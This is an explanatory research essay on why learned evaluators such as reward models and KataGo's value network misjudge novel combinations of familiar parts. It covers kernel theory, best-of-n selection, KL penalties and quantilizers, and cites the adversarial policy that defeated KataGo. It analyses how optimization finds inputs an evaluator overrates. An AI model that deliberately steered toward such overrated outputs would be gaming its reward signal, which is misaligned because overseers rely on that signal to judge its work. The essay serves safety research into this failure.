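# Novel Combinations of Familiar Parts as a Hidden Distribution Shift for Learned Evaluators

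## The claim that familiar parts can form wholes an evaluator has never seen

A learned evaluator is a model trained on examples to score inputs. Engines for the board game Go contain one, a network that estimates the chance of winning from a given board position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine and far above human level. In the games it lost to this program, KataGo first built a large ring of connected stones. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often a single move before the opponent captured the ring.

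KataGo's training games were full of ordinary stones, fights and captures. One explanation of the collapse is that those games included few or no large rings under attack. The general claim extends this explanation well beyond Go. An evaluator's training data can include every part of an input but not the whole that those parts form. Such a gap is hard to notice, and a process that searches for high scores tends to find the wholes that the evaluator overrates.

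### Parts, distributions and evaluators

A part is a feature, attribute or component of an input, such as the colour of an animal in a picture. The marginal distribution of a part is how often each of its values occurs, regardless of the other parts, and the joint distribution is how often each combination of values occurs. For example, a collection of 50 pink flamingos and 50 grey elephants has the same marginal distributions as a collection of 50 grey flamingos and 50 pink elephants, because half of the animals in each are pink and half are elephants. But their joint distributions don't overlap, because no combination of colour and species appears in both collections.

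The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and a distribution shift is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it meets in use. The shift between the two animal collections is total, but checking one feature at a time would not reveal it. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) study shifts in which the marginal distributions hardly change but the joint distribution may change a great deal. They point out that even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the support of its training data without further assumptions about the shift.

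A novel combination is an input whose parts all occur in the training data but never together in that arrangement. Responding correctly to such inputs is called compositional generalization. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a pink elephant, which anyone who knows the color pink and elephants can picture at once.

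Two kinds of learned evaluator matter most here. A reward model scores the outputs of another model, usually a language model, and learns from preferences. People (or an AI system in their place) compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the probability that answer $a$ wins against answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}},$$

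where $r$ is the reward model's score, and training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Nobody supplies the scores themselves. The data contain only comparisons between answers that somebody happened to put side by side. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives, because developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

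A game engine's value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo's value network learns from games the engine plays against itself. For each position, training moves the estimate toward the game's actual result. This training is limited by the positions the engine's own style of play leads to, not by human data, since it uses no human labels.

### The argument, step by step

1. Training data cover parts far better than they cover combinations of parts.
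2. An evaluator's score is constrained only where it has data. Elsewhere the score depends on the model's architecture and training procedure, and nothing checks it.
3. The true value of a whole can depend on interactions, meaning effects of parts occurring together that are not the sum of their separate effects.
4. Optimization seeks high scores, and a high score can come from real quality or from an error in the evaluator's favour.
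5. Therefore optimization can reach wholes that the evaluator overrates, while every part of them looks ordinary.

In an invented example, a model learns from patient records to score treatments. Patients who took neither of two medicines gained 0 on some scale of health, those who took only the first gained 3, and those who took only the second gained 4. The two together are poisonous, with a true effect of −10, but no patient took both. A model that adds up the separate effects gives the pair +7, the highest score of the four options, so an optimizer prescribes it. A model that gives the pair −10 fits the records equally well. The pair is missing from the records because doctors knew it was poisonous and avoided it, but the records don't include that reason.

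Training data can clearly leave the score of an unseen whole undetermined. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that predict the effects of actions. Predictors that agree everywhere on the training support may still disagree on new combinations. But the wording "constrained only where it has data" is too strong if it is read as "arbitrary everywhere else", because a trained network extends its scores to new inputs in some systematic way. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in one simplified class of models, the score of an unseen pair is the sum of the values the model has attached to each half. That rule is right whenever the halves do not interact, but it can be badly wrong when they do. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) points to theoretical work on the structural conditions that make prediction for unseen combinations possible,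 and on the failures that follow when those conditions do not hold.

The conclusion is also only that this can happen, and showing that it tends to happen takes further argument. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of a model that reproduces the known value of every design in its data and scores every other design at random. An optimizer may then return an unseen design with a high score and a very low real value. If the model instead gives every unseen design a score of minus infinity, the optimizer returns the best design already in the data, which is safe but no improvement. Practical methods fall between these two extremes. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of test problems for optimizing molecules, robot bodies and the like from fixed data, treats the conflict between staying near the data and leaving it to find something better as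 a core challenge of the field. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes much the same difficulty, that the best designs may lie where data are thin and the search can end up where the learned model is unreliable.

There are more possible combinations of familiar parts than an evaluator can see in training, so the dispute is mostly about how evaluators score the unseen combinations and how hard the optimizer pushes toward them.

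### Counting combinations

A form with ten fields and ten options in each can be completed in $10^{10}$ ways. The fields are the parts, and a completed form is a whole. A million training examples, with each field chosen uniformly and independently, cover at most $10^6/10^{10}$ of the wholes, or 0.01%. They cover a much larger share of the possible combinations of two or three fields.

| Fields taken together | Number of such combinations | Expected appearances of each |
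|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 210 million | 1 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0001 |

About 37% of the six-way combinations of options never appear in the data, because the draws are random and each combination occurs only once on average. An auditor who checks only single options, pairs and triples would miss this gap, since all of those occur hundreds of times.

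Whether this matters depends on how the fields interact. If the true value of a form is a sum of effects of single fields and pairs, the evaluator has to estimate only a few thousand numbers from a million examples. If the value depends on the combination of entries in six particular fields, the evaluator has an average of about one example per combination and none for more than a third of them. No training procedure can learn the values of those missing combinations without some further assumption about the pattern.

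The same arithmetic also supports an objection to the argument. A new form from this distribution has at least a 99.99% chance of being a novel combination, so an ordinary test set consists almost entirely of novel combinations. An evaluator that does well on that test set already handles them, on average. Novelty alone therefore cannot be the problem, since machine learning would rarely work if it were.

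The average does not determine how accurate the evaluator is on the forms it ranks highest. Suppose its errors on different forms were independent and normally distributed. The largest overestimate would be about four standard deviations in a test set of ten thousand forms, and more than six among all ten billion. An optimizer that can search all ten billion will tend to favour overestimated forms, because it maximizes true value plus error. How much error ends up in the winning form depends on how widely true values vary compared with the errors. Real errors are also far from independent. Learning the right rule makes an evaluator right about billions of forms at once, but missing an interaction makes it wrong about a whole family of them, and a search can find that mistake much more easily than an isolated one.

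Real data also differ from the evenly drawn form in that their parts are correlated. Nam and colleagues use a task called Push-T, in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. The recorded runs come from experts, and an expert who is far from the block moves toward it. The data include many positions far from the block and many movements in every direction, but few cases where an agent far from the block moves away from it. Adding more expert runs does little to fill this gap, whereas in the evenly drawn form more draws eventually fill every gap. Nam and colleagues regard full coverage of the joint space as unrealistic in many control problems. Testing faces the same growth in combinations, and according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), current evaluation frameworks usually test under weaker constraints to keep the number manageable.

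### Where the question arises

The question matters in practice because of a hope about how AI systems might exceed human ability without becoming dangerous. A system would combine ideas, moves or steps that all lie within human data, and do so better than any person has. The results would be superhuman, but people could trust them because each part is familiar.

There are decent reasons to believe the part of this about ability. The If Anyone Builds It page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that even wholly novel insight is "built of mundane parts", so training on human data need not limit what a system can do. The page supports only the premise about ability, not the hope about safety. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in its data.

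That chess result is weaker evidence for recombination than it seems. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to low-temperature sampling, which chooses the model's most probable moves and so averages out the separate mistakes of many players. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify this as "skill denoising", for which they assume that test inputs lie within the training support. They reserve "skill generalization" for inputs that never occur in training. Their setup for skill generalization does require recombination, because they spread invented facts across simulated experts and ask questions that need two facts in sequence, where no single expert knows both. They argue that a model can answer these questions if it favours simple solutions and if chaining facts is simpler than memorizing every two-step answer.

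Kuba and colleagues give a precise condition under which familiar parts can be combined into good new designs, such as proteins. If a design's true value is a sum of terms that each depend on one small group of variables, the data must contain the best setting of each group, but these settings can appear in different examples. A method that uses this structure can then combine them into a near-optimal design that nobody has made. The guarantee no longer holds if the groups are wrong and two variables interact across them.

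The safety half of the hope also assumes that if each part is acceptable, the whole is too, and the two medicines show how that assumption fails. The research organization Ought argued for machine learning systems that work through human-understandable steps, with people supervising the reasoning directly, partly to avoid systems that game a measure of outcomes. This proposal is more careful than trusting any sequence of familiar steps, because the breakdown of the task is also meant to be understandable. Where people cannot judge the assembled result, though, a learned evaluator has to judge it for them. The same question about wholes applies to anchoring methods such as quantilizers and KL penalties, which keep an optimizer's outputs close to a reference distribution, usually one learned from human data.

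### Novel combinations, novel parts and rare inputs

Suppose an evaluator of animal pictures misjudges a picture of a pink elephant. If its training data included pink flamingos and grey elephants but no pink elephants, the picture is a novel combination. If the data included nothing pink, the picture has a novel part. If the data included three pink elephants among a million pictures, the picture is a rare input, and the evaluator had a few examples to learn from.

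Nam and colleagues define novel combinations as the set difference $C^{\times} \setminus C^{\text{tr}}$, which they call the combinatorial gap. Here $C^{\times}$ is the set of all inputs that can be built from part values in the training support, and $C^{\text{tr}}$ is the set of combinations in that support. An input with a novel part lies outside $C^{\times}$. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) treats that as a different problem, interpolation if the missing value falls between known ones and extrapolation if it lies beyond them. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) distinguishes novel combinations from data in which every group is present but some groups are much larger than others.

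Developers can give rare examples more weight in training, but weighting can't help when there are no examples. Checking one feature at a time reveals a novel part but misses a novel combination of familiar parts. For example, Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks with goals that lead into thinly covered combinations, and designed all eight to pass three separate tests that each factor is familiar when taken alone.

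Whether an input counts as a novel combination of familiar parts depends on how one divides it. If the parts of a Go position are single points, each black, white or empty, then every position consists of familiar parts, and almost every position well into a game is a novel combination, including thousands that KataGo evaluates well. If the parts are groups of stones with recognizable shapes, a large ring may be a part that was missing from training. The claim that all the parts were familiar therefore means little until someone has named the parts, preferably before looking at where the evaluator failed. And if KataGo's games against itself did occasionally produce rings, its failure on them is a failure on rare inputs, and training on more examples of the same kind might be enough to fix it.

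## What mathematics says about scoring an unseen combination

Suppose an answer can have two traits. In training, answers with neither trait are worth 0, answers with either trait alone are worth 1, and no answer has both. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the traits, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every scorer of the form

$$f(z_1, z_2) = z_1 + z_2 + c\,z_1 z_2$$

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the number $c$ is, because $z_1 z_2$ is zero in every training example. With $c = 0$ the scorer is additive and gives the pair 2, its highest score. If the traits interact as the two medicines did, and the pair is really worth −10, the right value is $c = -12$, but a million more examples of the same three kinds would not reveal it.

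Something other than the data must therefore determine $c$. A designer can assume that $c$ is zero, or train a flexible model and accept whatever value training produces. There are theorems about both approaches.

### Assuming that the parts do not interact

Dong and Ma analyse scorers that are additive by construction, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own part. They ask when two such scorers that agree on the training distribution $P$ must also agree on a new distribution $Q$. The quantity $\tau$ measures this and is the largest value of $D_Q / D_P$ for any two additive scorers. Here $D_P$ is the average squared difference between the two scorers on inputs from $P$, and $D_Q$ is the same average on inputs from $Q$.

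If $\tau$ is 5, the squared disagreement between two additive scorers is at most five times as large on $Q$ as on $P$. If $\tau$ is infinite, their agreement in training puts no limit on how much they can disagree on $Q$.

Additivity alone doesn't keep $\tau$ finite. Take the collection of pink flamingos and grey elephants again. Every flamingo in it is pink and every elephant is grey, so the data never separate the effect of color from the effect of species. Adding 5 to the value of pink and subtracting 5 from the value of flamingo leaves every training score as it was, but it raises the score of a pink elephant by 5. One grey flamingo in the data removes this freedom, because an additive scorer must then satisfy

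$$f(\text{pink elephant}) = f(\text{pink flamingo}) + f(\text{grey elephant}) - f(\text{grey flamingo}).$$

Dong and Ma's theorem for two discrete parts generalizes this. Suppose we draw a dot for each color and each species, and join a color to a species if they occur together in training. If the drawing is connected, and every color and species in $Q$ also occurs in $P$, then $\tau$ is finite. We can then find the score of any missing pair by adding and subtracting known scores along a path through the drawing. Ten colors and ten species make 100 possible pairs, and 19 well-chosen ones are enough to connect all the dots. But if only a few rare pairs join otherwise separate clusters, small errors on those pairs can become large errors elsewhere, and the bound on $\tau$ grows.

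For parts measured on a continuous scale, the theorem assumes that each part has the same marginal distribution in $P$ and $Q$ and that every two parts are jointly Gaussian. With $d$ parts,

$$\tau \le \frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the parts' correlation matrix in training. With two parts whose correlation is $\rho$, that eigenvalue is $1 - |\rho|$. The bound is 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and 200 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1 the two parts always occur together, nothing can separate their effects, and the bound is infinite. This is what it means to require a well-conditioned covariance: no part, and no weighted sum of parts, may be almost predictable from the rest.

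These guarantees concern agreement between additive scorers. They bound error only if some additive scorer is close to the truth on both distributions. In the two-trait example, the drawing is connected, so additivity determines the pair's score as $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$, which is off by 12 if the true score is −10.

Dong and Ma relax the assumption a little by allowing two groups of parts, with arbitrary interactions inside each group and none between the groups. Their result requires the distribution of each whole group, not only of each part, to stay the same, and their proof does not extend to three groups. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* reaches a related result for predictors of the form $f(x) + g(y)$, where $y$ stands for the more complex features. In the best case, the error bound depends only on how much the marginal distribution of $y$ shifts, no matter how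 much the joint distribution shifts.

In a simulation, Dong and Ma drew the true values from a random additive function and compared an additive network with a more expressive unrestricted one. The additive network's loss was 0.00100 on the training distribution and 0.00118 on the shifted one. The unrestricted network's loss rose nearly twelvefold, from 0.00105 to 0.01235. The comparison favours the additive network because the true function was also additive. The unrestricted network could have represented that function too, but it did not learn it accurately from data that fit it.

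To show that unrestricted networks have no such guarantee, Dong and Ma construct a two-layer network that is zero on every training input but has an arbitrarily high bump at a point some distance away. Adding this network to an accurate evaluator changes none of its training scores but can make it badly wrong at that point. The construction doesn't show whether training would ever produce such an evaluator. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* found that the outputs of trained networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. That result mostly concerns values beyond the training range, which are novel parts. For novel combinations, the sharpest results come from kernel models.

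### Why a kernel model adds

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity between two data points, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) defines it. A kernel model scores an input by its similarity to each training example,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i),$$

where training chooses the weights $a_i$. Such models matter here because very wide neural networks, and networks that start with large weights, behave much like them. The internal features of these networks hardly change during training, and most of the learning consists of finding weights for features that are already there.

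Lippl and Stachenfeld study kernels they call compositionally structured, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Under such a kernel, pink is as different from red as from grey. They regard this as a best case for compositional generalization, because the division into parts is built in. They also prove that an infinitely wide network with random weights preserves this property.

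The two-part case takes only a few lines. Let $k_2$, $k_1$ and $k_0$ be the similarity of inputs that share both parts, one part or neither. If no pink elephant occurred in training, no training example has similarity $k_2$ to it. Every pink example has similarity $k_1$, so does every elephant, and all the others have $k_0$. Its score is therefore

$$k_0 \sum_i a_i + (k_1 - k_0)\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{pink}} a_i + \sum_{i\ \text{elephant}} a_i\Big),$$

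which is a constant, plus a number for pink, plus a number for elephant. A pair that did occur in training gets one more term, $(k_2 - 2k_1 + k_0)\,a_i$, which belongs to that pair alone. This extra term is what allows the model to fit any training scores at all, however strongly the parts interact. An unseen pair has no such term.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove the general version for any number of parts. On a new input the model adds up one value for each part and one for each partial combination that occurred in training. For three parts of which only the first two have appeared together, the score is

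$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_{12},$$

where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the values of the single parts and $v_{12}$ is the correction for the first two occurring together.

If three traits are worth 1 each, but any two together are also worth only 1 because they duplicate each other, each pair carries a correction of −1. A model of this class trained on all the pairs can use these corrections to score the unseen triple as $3 - 3 = 0$. If the triple is actually worth −10, the model has no term that could represent the difference.

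An evaluator of this class can thus score every training example correctly as a whole, including thousands whose parts interact, and still score an unseen pair part by part. The interactions it learned still have some effect on that score. If pink lowers the value of most animals, the number for pink will be low, and a pink elephant will lose points for it. But the score won't include any effect specific to pink elephants.

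There are also tasks that such a model can't generalize on at all. Suppose it should give a high score to two items of the same class and a low score to two items of different classes, and should work out unseen pairs by the rule that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Let A and B belong to one class and D and E to another. For unseen pairs an additive score $s$ satisfies

$$s(A,B) + s(D,E) = s(A,E) + s(D,B),$$

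so the two matching pairs cannot both score higher than the two mismatched ones. A good answer has to match its question. If question and answer were the only two parts, a model of this class could not judge the fit of a pairing it had never seen.

### Errors when an additive rule is right

Even when adding the values of the parts would give the right answer, a model may not learn the right sums during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this happens.

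They call one of them memorization leak. Among all the weights that fit the data, gradient descent on a kernel model finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, and that usually spreads the credit for a score over every available term. Some of a training pair's value ends up in the term that belongs to that pair alone, where it is useless for other pairs. In their example, each of two parts has a value from −4 to 4 and the true score is the sum. The training set consists of the 17 pairs, out of 81, in which at least one part is 0. The model learns those perfectly and multiplies the right answer for every other pair by

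$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of part values that appear in training combined with everything (in this example only 0, so $p = 1$). $S$ measures how strongly the model's features represent single parts. $S$ is 1/2 when the features represent only single parts, and smaller when they also represent whole pairs. With $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, $m$ is 2/3, and an unseen pair worth 8 scores about 5.3. With the same $S$ and $p = 4$, $m$ rises to 0.89.

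The leak makes an evaluator underrate excellent unseen combinations and overrate terrible ones. If inputs with nothing in common have zero similarity, the same equations give the pair in the two-trait example a score of 1.18 when $S = 0.4$, which is lower than the purely additive 2 but higher than either trait alone. When $S = 0.3$, the pair scores 0.73, and an optimizer would choose a single trait instead. A detail of the architecture can therefore determine whether the bad pair ranks highest, though neither score is anywhere near −10.

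Shortcut bias is more dangerous, because it can make a model reverse the correct rule on unseen combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld use a task with a context and two features. In context 1 only the first feature determines the category, and in context 2 only the second does. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The hardest version withholds every input whose first feature indicates category 2 while the second indicates category 1. Of the 27 remaining inputs in each context, 18 belong to category 1 in context 1, and 18 belong to category 2 in context 2. The context alone therefore predicts two thirds of the training data. A model that relies on context and memorizes the exceptions fits the training set perfectly but gets every withheld input wrong, because they are all exceptions. In the simple kernel models, accuracy on the withheld inputs was always either 100% or 0%, depending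 on the network's depth and type of unit. When Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld fewer combinations, so that context predicted only 9/16 of the training data, a much wider range of models succeeded.

No interaction is missing from the data in this case. The training examples are enough to support the right rule, and a sum of part and pair terms can express it. But the gap in the joint distribution created a correlation that could lead a learner to a wrong rule.

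### How far real networks follow the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on image networks that are not guaranteed to follow the theorem. Each input combined several pictures, which were handwritten digits for the convolutional networks and CIFAR-10 photographs for the residual networks and vision transformers. On the addition task, they used 20,000 training samples for the convolutional networks and 40,000 for the others, and repeated each experiment with ten random assignments of picture categories to values.

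A sum of terms for parts and seen combinations predicted the networks' responses well. Scores for unseen pairs rose almost linearly with the true values, but too slowly, as memorization leak implies. The slope moved closer to the correct one when training included every combination of more values, and when the two digits were farther apart in the image. Greater distance made the convolutional networks' internal features less entangled, but this effect was much weaker in vision transformers. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest, with 30,000 samples for convolutional networks and 40,000 for the others.

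This is good evidence that trained networks often add, but weaker evidence that they can do nothing else. An additive rule solves both tasks, so training gave a network that found one no pressure to learn anything different. Lippl and Stachenfeld give no numerical bounds for deep networks and did not test large language models, and they note that other learning mechanisms could escape the restriction.

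The obvious candidate is feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representation. An evaluator of pairs of medicines that treats each medicine as a separate name can't predict that an unseen pair is dangerous. But a network might learn that certain medicines slow breathing, and that combining any two of them is dangerous. It could then give a low score to an unseen pair of these medicines, because it has already seen the same combination of effects under other names. The theorem assumes that different names are equally dissimilar and that the features stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to such a network.

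Experiments give mixed evidence on whether networks learn the helpful features. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, but also cites many studies in which they handle new combinations poorly. One explanation it considers is that a network builds the orderly code only for combinations it has encountered, just as a lookup table could have regular entries for every combination in its data and no entry for a new one. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations in basic settings. The same paper shows that if a network's features are linear in the concepts, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalization. For ten colors and ten species, that would be 20 pairs, close to the minimum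 of 19 in the additive case. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) goes beyond kernels to give a necessary and sufficient condition for general neural networks, and presents this as complementary to Lippl and Stachenfeld's more detailed account of one regime.

### Exceptions, linking facts and local mechanisms

Other recent work looks at what happens between the extremes of a perfectly additive world and an arbitrary one. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, train kernel models on a ranking that has one exception. The model learns that A beats B, B beats C and so on down the list, and also that one particular low item beats one particular higher item. Chess has rules like this: a queen is usually worth more than a knight, yet sacrificing a queen sometimes wins the game.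 They prove that the model's score for items $j$ and $k$ is

$$\begin{cases} r_j - r_k & \text{if the pair was not in training,} \\ m\,y_{jk} + (1-m)(r_j - r_k) & \text{if it was,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is a learned rank, $y_{jk}$ is the recorded result, and $m$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the model memorizes.

The term that memorizes the exception thus acts only on the exceptional pair. The exception affects other pairs only by distorting the ranks. In models that both memorize and generalize, the exception typically reverses the learned order of the items between the two exceptional ones. With some settings, the model memorizes the exception but gets unseen regular pairs wrong. Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations. These models generalized by the ranking and made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts,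 which extends the evidence beyond image networks.

Suppose raters discover that two normally good traits are bad together and label some examples accordingly. A reward model of this kind applies the correction only to the labelled combination. The correction also changes the values the model gives each trait separately, and those changes may be wrong for everything else.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for worlds that really are additive. The model places each entity at a point and represents each relation as a displacement, so the fact "$a$ stands in relation $r$ to $b$" requires $x_a + r = x_b$. One relation in the world, $z$, always equals relation $x$ followed by relation $y$. If the training facts include $z$ only between entities that lie on none of the observed $x$-then-$y$ paths, they don't constrain how $z$ relates to $x$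 and $y$, so the model can fit every fact and still get that relationship wrong. Rydel's criterion identifies such cases from the training facts alone by checking whether some change to the model would alter the unseen inference without affecting any training error.

In his experiments, one additional fact closed most or all of the gap, as the single grey flamingo did. He trained linear networks of one, two and three layers in 200 generated worlds for each depth, then added a fact that joined the two ends of an observed path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, the networks retrieved 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the withheld compositions, respectively. Identical networks trained for just as long on only the old facts retrieved 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6%, each within one percentage point of its accuracy before the extra training.

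Rydel also found that a law can follow from the data and still take very long to learn. Among 16 laws that the training facts determined, the median learning time in one-layer networks ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes. The slow laws depend on directions that the data constrain only weakly, much like the small eigenvalues in Dong and Ma's bound. An evaluator whose training stopped early could therefore be wrong about combinations even when its data determined the right answer. All of this holds only for additive worlds and linear networks.

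*Learning by Analogy* (2025) replaces additivity with a requirement that the training data cover local mechanisms. It assumes that a hierarchy of causes generates the data, with each variable depending on a few parents. If the parent values behind each variable in an unseen combination also occurred in some training combination, then models that match on the training combinations must match on the unseen one. Suppose lighting and color together determine the shade of an animal in a picture, and species and pose determine its outline. The result then covers a picture with a new combination of all four factors if its pairing of lighting and color and its pairing of species and pose each occurred in training, even in different pictures. The parents within each mechanism can interact arbitrarily strongly, but someone still has to know, or the network has to discover, which variables belong together.

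### Why most novel combinations are harmless

Almost every new form in the ten-field example is a novel combination, yet an evaluator can still do well on such forms on average. The theorems explain why, and they narrow the general claim: a novel combination causes trouble only if it involves an interaction of an order or kind that the training data did not cover. The order of an interaction is the number of parts that must occur together to produce it. If no interaction in the form involves more than three fields, an evaluator has to learn 91,216 independent numbers, and a million training examples provide about eleven examples per number. It can then score all ten billion forms. Allowing interactions of order four raises the count to about 1.5 million, which exceeds the number of examples. The evaluator then needs some further pattern, such as most of the possible interactions being zero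 or many of them following a common rule. The success of machine learning on ordinary test sets suggests that such patterns are common.

Novelty is also harmless when it has no effect on the value. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the causes of an image into an invariant part that determines the label and a changing part that does not. In its example, a picture of a cow on the moon, the cow is the invariant part and the background is the changing part. If the change affects only some of the pixels, as a new background does, a model can in principle recognize the cow however strange the background is. If it affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the classes must be clearly distinct and the change moderate. These guarantees are stronger than novel combinations require, since they cover backgrounds that never occurred in training. But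 they fail if the changing part influences the label, and with an evaluator we often don't know whether it does. For example, the patient can't be treated as background when scoring advice to take aspirin for a fever, which may be reasonable for an adult but dangerous for a small child.

A low average error can hide an interaction that matters. Suppose the two-trait pair appeared once in a million test inputs, and the evaluator scored it 2 when its true score was −10. The error would add only 0.00014 to the average squared error, but a search for the highest-scoring answer would return that pair every time.

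## Whether staying close to human data keeps an optimizer on familiar combinations

Anchoring an optimizer to human data is the usual defence against outputs that exploit an evaluator's mistakes. How well it works for novel combinations depends on whether it keeps the whole output close to human data or only each part.

### How selection finds errors

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ candidate answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is bad but outscores every sound one. The winner is then bad whenever the $n$ candidates include at least one of these, which happens with probability

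$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n.$$

That is about 0.1% for the best of 10 and 63% for the best of 10,000. The evaluator is the same in both cases, and it would get the same excellent score on a test of random answers.

This calculation assumes that the bad candidates outscore *every* sound one. Suppose instead that they are just as common, but 1% of all candidates are sound and score even higher. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formula that covers this case. The probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer is $F^n - G^n$, where $F$ is the chance that a random candidate scores no higher than that answer, and $G$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the bad candidates as a group, $F$ is 0.99 and $G$ is 0.9899.

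| Candidates | Bad winner, if bad ones outscore all others | Bad winner, if 1% of candidates are sound and score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 0 |

In the last column, stronger selection first makes the problem worse and then removes it. An overrated combination is therefore a problem for a strong optimizer only if the evaluator ranks it above the best sound outputs.

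An evaluator that adds up the values of parts gives its highest score to the combination of the best parts, even when those parts are bad together. For example, it would score two medicines highly as a pair if each works well alone, even if they are harmful when taken together.

### Penalties, samples and quantilizers

The most common form of anchoring subtracts a penalty from the score. A developer trains the model to maximize

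$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of the optimized model's answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference distribution and $r$ is the score. The KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, in units called nats, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution has a simple form:

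$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Optimizing with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. An answer that the reference model never produces stays at zero, but language models give some probability to almost any text. Suppose bad candidates make up one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers and score 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. With $\beta = 1$ they make up 1.5% of the optimized model's answers, and with $\beta = 0.5$ they make up 69%. Doubling the overestimate to 10 points has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the penalty protects least against the largest errors.

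Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the size of an overestimate doesn't matter once the answer ranks first. It can make any answer at most $n$ times as common as in the reference. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.40 nats for 10 candidates and 8.21 for 10,000. Earlier papers had used this expression as the exact value. To show that it isn't, Beirami and colleagues describe a model with two equally likely answers. However many samples it draws, its divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every single answer is so rare that the same one is unlikely to turn up twice among the $n$ samples. Long texts usually satisfy this condition.

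The quantilizer comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options by estimated value but doesn't take the best one. It picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution. No option can then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

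$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, E_{\mathrm{ref}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.01$, a disaster that occurs in one in 10,000 reference actions occurs in at most 1% of the quantilizer's actions. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the disaster is or why the evaluator failed to predict it. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a related optimality theorem as more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. According to this theorem, if we know a safe policy and know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative, we might as well use something like a quantilizer.

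The bound helps only if the reference distribution has a low expected cost. *When to use quantilization* suggests why it might: people who specify a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but they should remember the ones they often commit themselves. Even when the expected cost is low, the best-scoring options can all be harmful. If the only way to score in the top 1% is to do something harmful, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does something harmful every time. The theorem still holds, because the harmful options then make up at least 1% of the reference distribution.

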